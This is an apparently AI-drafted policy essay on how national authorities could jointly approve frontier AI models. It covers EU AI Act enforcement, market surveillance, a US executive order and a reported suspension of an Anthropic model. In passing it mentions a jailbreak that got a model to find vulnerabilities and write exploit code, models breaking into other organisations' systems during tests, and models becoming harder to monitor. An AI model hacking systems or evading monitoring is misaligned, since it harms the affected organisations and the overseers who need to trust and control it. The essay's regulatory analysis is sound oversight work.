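# How national AI authorities could reach binding joint decisions on approving frontier models

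## What a joint approval decision is

A joint approval decision is a single decision by the authorities of several countries on whether a product may go on sale in all of them. European governments already decide this way, or nearly so, about many new medicines and about genetically modified crops. Governments have written rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and they test some of them. But as of late 2026, no group of countries appears to decide jointly whether a developer may release one.

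### Frontier models

The word "frontier" is relative. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply it to general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so the set of frontier models changes as more capable ones are released. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for regulating such models in the United States, gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples, but newer models have long since surpassed both.

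A model is the trained network, which its developer stores as a file of numbers called weights. An AI system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot. EU law has separate rules for models and systems.

A regulator needs a firmer criterion than "most advanced", so the EU AI Act uses a more narrowly defined class, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The same site defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, which is close to the everyday meaning of "frontier". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations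 (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, so a model can fall behind the frontier and still exceed it.

### Approval and market surveillance

Approval means that a product cannot be released without a regulator's permission. For example, a company needs a marketing authorisation before it can sell a painkiller in an EU country. Under Article 6 of the EU's medicines directive, either the national authorities or the EU must grant it. A companion regulation also bars certain listed medicines from the whole EU until they are authorised (EUR-Lex, 2022 version). *Certified Safe* adds that permission is based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety, and that in some industries a firm needs permission even to develop the product.

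The teddy bear needs no such permission. Its manufacturer assesses it against EU requirements, compiles the technical documentation, issues a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. The European Commission describes these steps as the manufacturer's own responsibility. According to the European Union's *CE marking* page, the marking is the manufacturer's declaration that the toy complied with the rules when it reached the market.

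Market surveillance is the inspection that comes afterwards. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation (on EUR-Lex) lets inspectors demand documents and embedded software, inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. If the company does not fix a problem, they can ban the product, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from buyers. In 2025, national authorities filed 4,671 alerts about dangerous non-food products, 16% of them about toys, and reported 5,794 follow-up actions such as withdrawals and recalls, according to the European Commission (*Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026).

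The practical difference is what happens when the regulator does nothing. A teddy bear can be sold without being inspected, but where the law requires approval, a painkiller can't be sold until the regulator has examined it. *Certified Safe* recounts how American drug approval began after 1937, when a company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The law Congress passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety, but a new drug was approved automatically if the Food and Drug Administration didn't deny it within 60 days. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. Every approval scheme needs a default rule for what happens when the deadline passes without agreement. If the default is release, a product can be released just because the regulator was slow.

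Most public authorities with legal powers over AI resemble the toy inspectors. *Recital 153* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls on each Member State to designate at least one market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates and monitors the bodies that assess products. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026) confirms that the Commission alone is responsible for general-purpose models. It also makes the Commission responsible for checks before sale, but these cover certain AI systems, not models.

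So before a European country could take part in joint approvals, legislators would have to give its AI authority an approval power that it now lacks. The usual market surveillance remedies also work better for some models than for others. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off, which withdraws it more completely than a recall could withdraw a toy. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and *Certified Safe* points out that access to the weights is functionally equivalent to having trained the model. A recall cannot reach those copies, so for such models the decision before release is almost the only one that matters.

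### The three tasks of a network

Regulators who want to act together have to decide who evaluates the product, who reconciles their views of it, and who makes the final decision.

Evaluation means reading the company's evidence, running tests and writing down the findings. A group can give this work to a common agency or to a lead evaluator, a national authority that assesses the product on behalf of all. EU product law allows countries to share this work to a limited extent. Under the 2019 regulation on EUR-Lex, the Commission can designate a public laboratory in one country as a Union testing facility, which tests products for market surveillance authorities across the Union. Inspectors in one country may also use evidence from another without further formalities.

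The other authorities then have to respond. A concerned authority, one that did not lead the assessment but is bound by the result, may believe that the lead evaluator misread the tests, or it may accept every finding and still consider the risk too high. More testing can settle a dispute over how much a model helps a novice to make a pathogen, but not one over how much help is tolerable, because that is a judgement about acceptable risk on which two competent authorities can differ indefinitely. To limit disputes, a law can require a reasoned objection, a formal disagreement on grounds that the law allows, before any dispute procedure starts.

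The body that makes the final decision need not be the one that does the scientific evaluation. In the EU's centralised procedure for medicines, the European Medicines Agency carries out the evaluation, as the European Commission explains. The Commission grants the authorisation, which is valid in all Member States, according to *Medicines Approval system*, a guide from HMA, the network of national medicines agencies. This separation lets a political body answer for the decision, but it adds a second place where the procedure can stall.

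### Four grades of commitment

Suppose four countries have a joint procedure for approving frontier models. Three are content with a new model, but the fourth, Country D, thinks the model's safeguards are too weak. What D may do next depends on how far the four have committed themselves.

If the procedure ends in a joint opinion, D may disagree and keep the model out, and it owes the others at most an explanation. This makes joint opinions easy to agree to, and they can still influence a government that has no evaluators of its own.

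Under recognition with a right to refuse, D must accept the approval unless it can show grounds for an exception, so the model is allowed in if D does nothing. EU market surveillance already has a similar rule for findings of non-compliance. Under Article 11 of the 2019 regulation (EUR-Lex), when an authority in one Member State finds a product non-compliant, authorities elsewhere must presume the same unless one of them has reached the contrary conclusion through its own investigation. The article contains no matching presumption for products that an authority has examined and found compliant, so authorities have no general duty to accept one another's positive findings, as joint approval would require.

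When a vote binds the minority, D cannot opt out of the decision. It can argue and vote against it, but if it loses, its own authority must carry out the result. EU data protection regulators can bind one another this way.

When a common body makes the decision, its approval takes effect in D without any national act. D may still have an expert on the evaluating committee and a vote somewhere in the procedure. The centralised authorisation of medicines works this way.

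A binding vote and a common body both produce binding decisions, which an authority must carry out even if it voted against them. Neither guarantees that a decision is sound, since a common body can still sign off a poor evaluation. A careful joint opinion may persuade all four countries without compelling them.

### How EU law makes decisions binding

Most working examples come from the European Union, whose 27 members have given common institutions an unusual amount of legal power. The Commission proposes laws, and two bodies adopt them: the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national governments sit. A regulation directly binds people, companies and authorities in every Member State, while a directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own law.

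The Commission also carries out many of these laws, and governments retain some control over it through committees. In the examination procedure, a committee of Member States votes on the Commission's draft decision by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the population. For instance, the market surveillance regulation leaves it to the Commission to set the procedures for designating Union testing facilities, subject to such a vote. Sometimes neither supporters nor opponents reach a qualified majority, which causes much of the trouble over genetically modified crops.

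The EU courts in Luxembourg can annul decisions of the Commission and EU agencies. National courts hear challenges to national authorities and can refer questions of EU law to the Luxembourg courts. Countries outside the EU that wanted binding joint decisions on AI would have to create an equivalent system by treaty, or have each country's parliament give the group's decisions legal effect in that country.

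### Why countries might decide jointly, and why they might refuse

The most obvious reason for countries to decide together is to avoid duplication. If ten countries each require approval, a developer may have to provide ten sets of documents and ten forms of access for much the same tests, and the tenth evaluation will probably find little that the first nine missed.

Evaluators are also scarce. Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. The EU's experience offers some indirect support for this. Legislators postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because Member States had been late in setting up their authorities, according to the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex. Those duties concern systems, not frontier models, and the states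 may have been late for reasons other than a lack of experts. Still, if 27 states struggle to set up ordinary supervision on time, they seem unlikely to each build a team that can test a frontier model.

Some risks also cross borders. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model into the products other companies build on it. A country that refuses a model gains little protection if its neighbour approves it and the harm, or a copy of the weights, arrives from there. This seems a better argument for a binding procedure than duplicated work, because authorities can avoid duplication by sharing test reports, but sharing reports doesn't stop a neighbour from approving the model.

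Sovereignty is a reason against joint decisions. A government answers to its own voters for their safety, and it may not accept that foreign officials can outvote it on a technology with military uses. The developer's home country has a further reason to hesitate, because other countries could block a product of its own industry. Such national interests already appear in *Certified Safe*, which bases its case for approval partly on American national security and counts preserving American AI innovation among the challenges a scheme must meet.

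The need for secrecy makes joint decisions harder. Evaluators may need commercial secrets, details of a model's weaknesses and perhaps access to the weights, and every authority that holds such material is another target for thieves. *Certified Safe* cites RAND, an American policy institute, which found current security practices insufficient and doubted that even large investments would stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model. A group could let one or two trusted evaluators see everything and give its other members a summary, but those members would then have to bind themselves to a judgement they could not fully check.

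Developers are likely to object to the delay. According to *Certified Safe*, an American review team has 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug. That is one agency with no foreign counterparts to consult, and rounds of comment and objection between authorities would add to the time. A joint procedure could well be faster than ten national approvals one after another, though it would certainly be slower than releasing a model with no approval at all. Deadlines can limit delay to some extent, and restricted access can do the same for concerns about secrecy. Concerns about sovereignty are harder to address, because countries give up some sovereignty by agreeing to be bound by a joint decision.

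### Questions for each case

Any arrangement between regulators has to answer five questions, whatever the product.

- **Who evaluates?** It may be a common agency, one national authority on behalf of the rest, or each authority for itself.
- **Who may object, and why?** A law that accepts any serious worry invites many disputes. One that accepts only narrow scientific grounds leaves governments to dress up political worries as science.
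- **What breaks a deadlock?** A vote can do it, or a higher body, or a default rule. Defaults can be very simple: when two market surveillance authorities cannot agree on a language for a request for help, each writes in its own, under the 2019 regulation on EUR-Lex.
- **Who signs?** The signature fixes who answers for the decision, in politics and in court.
- **Who can appeal?** A company facing a national measure under that same regulation normally has at least 10 working days to put its side, and the authority must give exact grounds and tell the company what remedies national law offers. When several authorities decide together, a company, or a government on the losing side, also has to know which decision to challenge and before which court.

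## The EU AI Act: what national authorities and the Commission can decide

The EU already has a single supervisor for frontier models, the Commission. Article 88 of the AI Act gives it exclusive power to supervise the companies that provide general-purpose models and to enforce their obligations, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act. The Commission hands this work to its AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, so all of the Office's powers legally belong to the Commission.

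National authorities therefore neither approve frontier models nor vote on them, and the Commission doesn't approve them either. Developers don't need permission under the Act to release a model, and the Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before release. The Commission can, however, inspect models on behalf of the whole EU. Its powers to do so began on 2 August 2026, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

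### What a national authority can do about a model

If a national market surveillance authority, such as Spain's, is worried about a frontier model, it can ask the Commission to act where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. Article 88 sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't oblige the Commission to do anything.

The authority has a firmer right to information when it is investigating a high-risk AI system, meaning one that falls under stricter rules because of its use, for example in recruitment. If it can't finish the investigation because it can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must within 30 days supply whatever information the Office considers relevant. This information is for judging the system, not the model.

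National authorities can also investigate together, or jointly with the Commission. But paragraph 11 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* limits these joint investigations to categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more Member States. National authorities that shared a suspicion about a model could not use this article to jointly investigate the model itself.

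The remaining channel is the AI Board, where each Member State has one representative, appointed for a three-year term that can be renewed once. The AI Office attends without a vote and runs the secretariat. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, is an observer. The Act sets only one voting threshold for the Board, a two-thirds majority to adopt its rules of procedure, and leaves other voting arrangements to those rules.

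The more important limit is that the Board cannot make decisions on models, whatever the vote. Its tasks under *Article 66* of the Act include advising on the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models and giving opinions on warnings about particular models. The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but it can go ahead even if every representative advises against it.

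Governments vote on some of the procedural rules, but not on the result of any individual model's evaluation. The Commission must submit its detailed arrangements for evaluating models, and its rules on how it imposes fines, to a committee of Member States under the examination procedure.

The Act also leaves Member States' national security powers untouched. A government might try to use them to keep a model out of its country. The Act doesn't settle whether these powers would justify a ban on ordinary commercial sales, and a developer would probably challenge such a ban in court.

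### From an alert to a fine

The Commission can start investigating a model on its own initiative. It can also act on a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Commission selects. Panel members may not have ties to any AI provider, and they must publish a declaration of interests.

Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, which would bring extra obligations for its developer. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. After informing the Board, the Commission can use its powers, but it doesn't have to.

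The next step is usually a request for information. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the developer must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work. Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert. It can request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software query the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. This is the closest the Act comes to the work of a lead evaluator, but the Commission chooses whether and when to do it.

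Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern. No such condition applies to a restriction or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably still expect evidence. The developer can offer commitments during its dialogue with the Commission, which can make them binding and close the matter.

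The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The same ceiling applies to refusing access for an evaluation or giving misleading information. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

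### Which systems the AI Office supervises

Most people use a frontier model through a product such as a chatbot. The original Act gave the AI Office power to supervise such a product if the same company had developed both the product and its underlying model, but did not make that power exclusive. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced this rule in late July 2026, days before the original rule was due to apply. The new rule makes the power exclusive and extends it to cases where the model and the product come from different companies in the same corporate group.

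Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises two kinds of system:

- systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are themselves one, whoever developed the model.

The same-company rule has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI systems related to products under EU product law, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office can supervise a system's provider, but it can supervise a business that uses the system only if that business belongs to the provider's group. A bank or school that uses another company's chatbot therefore remains under national supervision.

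A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's supervision has to ask the Office to look into it. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules at issue and explain why the authority suspects a breach. The authority sends it through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and answer within four months, and it can refuse as long as it gives reasons.

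If the AI Office takes the case, it has the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can inspect premises, order access to the system and demand that the company keep its data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. Before it restricts or withdraws a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority, but it doesn't need the authority's agreement.

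In these cases, the AI Office can ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, and it can appoint national experts and investigative teams if their own authority agrees. The law therefore already allows officials from several countries to evaluate a frontier system together, as long as the AI Office wants them to.

### The Commission's check before sale

The 2026 amendment also gave the Commission a power that looks like approval. Some high-risk systems can't lawfully be sold in the EU without a conformity assessment by an outside body. The AI Office is now responsible for that assessment for the systems it supervises. The assessment must verify that the system meets the Act's requirements and "may be placed on the market".

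The Commission must entrust testing to notified bodies, the assessors that national authorities designate. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, but the provider pays them directly. The Commission can withdraw the task from a body that does it badly.

Very few systems are likely to need this check. Systems count as high-risk either because they are part of a regulated product or because they appear on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The same-company rule leaves the product-related systems with national authorities. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, according to the amendment's preamble on EUR-Lex. These systems identify people remotely, sort them by biometric traits or infer their emotions. The check would therefore mainly apply to biometric systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, or that are part of a very large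 platform. The high-risk requirements for these systems don't apply until December 2027.

The power also covers only a system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. The assessor doesn't have to check the underlying model for the risks that frontier models raise, such as the ability to help someone attack a power grid. The company can release the same model in an ordinary chatbot with no outside assessment. The power still sets a precedent, because the EU has accepted that the Commission can be responsible for a check before sale while specialist bodies do the testing. Extending it to models would require new legislation and a different set of tests.

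### How one country's ban can become everyone's

For the AI systems that remain under national supervision, the Act does provide for a binding joint decision to restrict a product already on the market. One country starts the process, which follows the steps in Articles 79 to 81. Article 81 sets out the "Union safeguard procedure".

1. **National evaluation.** An authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It checks whether the system complies with the Act.
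2. **Order to the company.** If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company gets at most 15 working days, or less if sectoral law sets a shorter period.
3. **National measure.** If the company doesn't do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country, or withdraws or recalls it. It notifies the Commission and the other Member States without undue delay, with its evidence and the company's arguments.
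4. **Objections.** The other authorities and the Commission have three months from the notification to object. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, they have 30 days.
5. **No objection.** The law treats the measure as justified, and the other authorities must make sure that suitable restrictions apply in their countries as well.
6. **Objection.** The Commission consults the authority and the company and decides whether the measure is justified. It has six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

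The Commission's decision binds all Member States, which don't vote at any point. If the Commission finds the measure justified, every Member State must restrict the system, including those that objected. If not, the country that took the measure must lift it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*.

If the other authorities do nothing for three months, one country's ban extends to the rest by default. This suits a procedure for dangerous products, because a mistaken ban usually does less harm than leaving a harmful system on sale. But the rule would work poorly for approvals without some changes. If silence counted as consent, a country without the staff to read the file would be accepting a model it had never examined.

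The Commission's deadline and the three-month period for objections both start with the notification, so if an authority objects on the last day, the Commission has only three months left to decide. Article 81 sets no default outcome if the Commission misses its deadline. Until it decides, the first country's provisional measure presumably stays in force only in that country.

A related rule, Article 82, lets a national authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority can order the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified.

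### An assistant built on another company's model

Suppose that in January 2028 a small software company launches an assistant that ranks job applicants. It runs on a frontier model from an unrelated American developer. The Spanish authority receives complaints that the assistant marks down women who have taken career breaks, and opens an investigation.

Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the authority can demand that the company hand over its documentation and the data it used to train and test the assistant. The authority can get the source code only if the code is necessary to assess compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient. The company replies that the bias comes from the American model, whose training it knows little about. The authority tries to get the information from the developer, fails, and asks the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

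The authority concludes that the assistant breaks the rules and gives the company 15 working days to fix it. The company does too little, so on 1 March the authority bans the assistant in Spain and notifies the other national authorities, which have until 1 June to object. If none objects, the ban extends to the whole EU. If Ireland objects in May, the Commission has until 1 September to decide, and both Spain and Ireland must follow its decision.

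The American model stays on the market throughout. A dozen other recruitment assistants with the same fault may be built on it, and the authority would have to proceed against each one separately. If the authority wants action against the model itself, it can only ask the Commission. The software company could help by complaining about the model's developer, a right Article 89 gives to businesses that build on a model.

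If the American developer had also made the assistant, the AI Office would have exclusive competence and Spain could not ban the assistant. The Spanish authority would send a reasoned request and might wait the full four months to learn whether the AI Office would take the case. Article 75 gives the Spanish authority no interim power. The authority could still check whether Spanish employers using the assistant were meeting their own obligations, because those employers are outside the developer's group.

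The difference makes sense because, when one company makes both the model and the assistant, the AI Office can trace a fault through both and order a remedy for either. But it has an odd result for Spanish applicants: the authority closest to them can act quickly against a small company's product, but can only send a letter if the same product comes from one of the world's largest AI developers.

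### The record to December 2026

Before August 2026 the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill. The main test was Anthropic's model Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried governments. OpenAI approached the Commission unprompted about access to a new model, whereas talks with Anthropic moved more slowly even after "four to five meetings", according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. In late May, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office would make sure it got access if needed once it had its enforcement powers.

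Just before those powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both had told the Commission before going public, and officials left open whether they would follow up formally, according to a news report on Euronext.

The AI Office began its formal follow-up on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, by sending model providers its first requests for information. Providers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers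 from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the new Article 75a says a company does not have to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. The article on information requests about models does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. It requires the provider to supply the information, and the provider can be fined for ignoring a request. If the August requests were based on that article, the companies had to answer them despite the title.

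In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, according to a press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These are all requests for information, the lowest step in the Commission's enforcement powers. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups called on the EU to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to market removal and fines. The signatories also argued that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check them. The second criticism seems more serious. Four months is a short time to judge enforcement,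 and starting with questions is normal, but stronger measures won't help much if the AI Office can't verify the answers.

That depends heavily on staff. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Both passages are subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so neither guarantees any posts.

National authorities have also had a slow start. Member States had until 2 August 2025 to publish how companies and the public could contact their AI authorities. More than 15 months later, at the AI Board's November 2026 meeting, governments were still reporting on the appointment of market surveillance authorities, judging by the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). High-risk obligations had been postponed by then, so the delay may have done little harm so far. It would matter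 more in a joint approval procedure, where a country without an authority would have no one to evaluate models or vote.

At that meeting, on 18 November, the Board also endorsed new rules of procedure. The Irish presidency of the Council chaired the meeting. Starting with the next one, which the Commission expects in early March, the Board will elect its chair for a two-year term. A fixed term may give the Board more continuity, but the change gives it no new power over models.

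### One supervisor or many

Legislators justified the AI Office's exclusive power over systems mainly by the need for coherent enforcement. The Act had already made the Commission responsible for the models, and in the preamble to the 2026 amendment they argued that having it also supervise closely linked systems would make enforcement clearer and more effective. For platforms and search engines, they added that the Commission already enforces the EU's digital services law against the same companies.

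The argument for a single supervisor is even simpler for models, because a frontier model has the same weights in every Member State. If 27 authorities could each order changes to it, a developer might receive incompatible orders. A single supervisor also needs only one team of experts and has more leverage over developers. If the Commission needed several meetings to discuss access to Mythos, a small Member State's national authority would probably have done worse.

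The main weakness is the reliance on one body, the AI Office. If the Office is short of staff or wrong about a case, no national authority can step in for the systems that the Office alone supervises. The duty to give reasons within four months creates some pressure, but Article 75 gives a national authority no further step if it finds the reasons poor.

The AI Office's place inside the Commission also raises a concern about its independence. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and without bias, but Article 64, on the AI Office, has no equivalent rule. The Commission also promotes AI in European industry and wants the United States to join a global agreement on AI. Either aim could make it more lenient or stricter with an American developer. There's no public evidence that this has happened, and the EU treaties require the Commission to be independent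 of governments. Still, a regulator with fewer other interests would be easier to believe.

Under central supervision, national authorities that never evaluate a frontier model will also find it hard to build the skills to do so, or to judge someone else's evaluation. If the EU later wanted national authorities to share in approving models, few of them might be able to.

The case for a single supervisor seems strong for models but weaker for the products built on them. How an AI assistant treats job applicants depends on language, local employment practice and how employers use it, and a national authority may well understand these better than the AI Office in Brussels. Giving national authorities a limited right to impose a temporary restriction while they wait for the AI Office's answer would address much of this concern, but it would make supervision somewhat less uniform.

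The Act requires the Commission to review these arrangements. By August 2028 it must report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029 it must assess how enforcement is organised, including whether the EU needs a separate agency, though EU law limits the decisions such an agency could take.

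## Frontier models outside EU law: national reviews, joint tests and proposed bodies

The Commission's powers over models rest on law that 27 countries share, but the United States shares no such law with Britain, Canada, China or Japan. A government outside the EU can test a model if the developer allows it, publish what it finds, and act against companies under its own statutes. The United States has unusual reach when it acts against companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American and an order to one of them can take a model away from users everywhere.

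### The American review

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its provisions on frontier models mostly concern hacking, not AI risk in general. The order's text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials.

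The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to select "trusted partners", which get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to the trusted partners, although commentators usually describe the period as 30 days before release. The government could therefore have a model for a month, and a few chosen organisations could then have it for a further period before the public does. The order sets no limit on that second period.

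None of this is approval in the legal sense. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or permit requirement, so a developer that ignores the framework doesn't violate it. The order also gives no one a right enforceable in court, so a developer unhappy with its treatment has no appeal under the order itself.

Officials finished the framework at the start of August (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House then decided to show the details only to participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October. It is unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to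 Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, governance consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but objects that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when the time runs out. About 100 organisations have early access to models, but no criteria for choosing these organisations have been published. De Mooy wants models to be released by default at the deadline unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. She also argues that the US government could publish its thresholds for AI while keeping its assessment methods secret, as it has long done in export controls on hardware and encryption.

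The secrecy is a larger problem for other countries than for the developers, who at least get to see the framework. Suppose a model passes the American review and its developer then offers it to Canada. Canadian officials wouldn't know what the NSA tested, how hard it tried or what would have counted as failing. They might trust the NSA anyway, as they do in intelligence matters, but they couldn't explain that decision to anyone who challenged it.

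### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the executive order, the US government showed that it could also stop a model without using the framework. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

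At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

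The dispute was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

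Anthropic ran those tests itself, in its own defence. The company also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's evaluators and the officials who issued the directive may have disagreed about how much a narrow jailbreak matters. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the directive gave no details of the security concern.

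On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations (more than 100, according to 9to5Mac), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Accounts of the length differ because the controls lasted 18 days and the shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

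This decision bound other countries that had no part in it. A hospital in Lyon or a bank in Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 lost it because of a letter from Washington to Anthropic. British evaluators had spent weeks helping to test the model's safeguards before the launch, but they had no say in the shutdown or the terms of the model's return. A French ban would not have had the same reach, because Anthropic could have blocked French users and carried on elsewhere.

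The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called it "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute and through a transparent process with technical grounds.

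The shutdown also changes what "voluntary" means in the executive order. While the controls on Anthropic were in force, Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI agreed to restrict the rollout for two weeks. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That seems a fair description of the pressure on a company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's main product. It is less accurate as law, since a developer could still refuse and make the government find a legal basis for stopping it.

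A bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the NSA access before they first release a covered model or deploy a substantially modified one. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. Reviewers would check whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more, and developers could generally deploy the model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Release would therefore be the default, much as it was under early American drug law. The approval would come from only one country, and the bill was still at the committee stage in November.

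### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have cooperated more on testing models than on making decisions about them. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. The institutes shared expertise but each used its own tasks, so they published two sets of findings side by side, with no joint verdict on whether the company should release the model.

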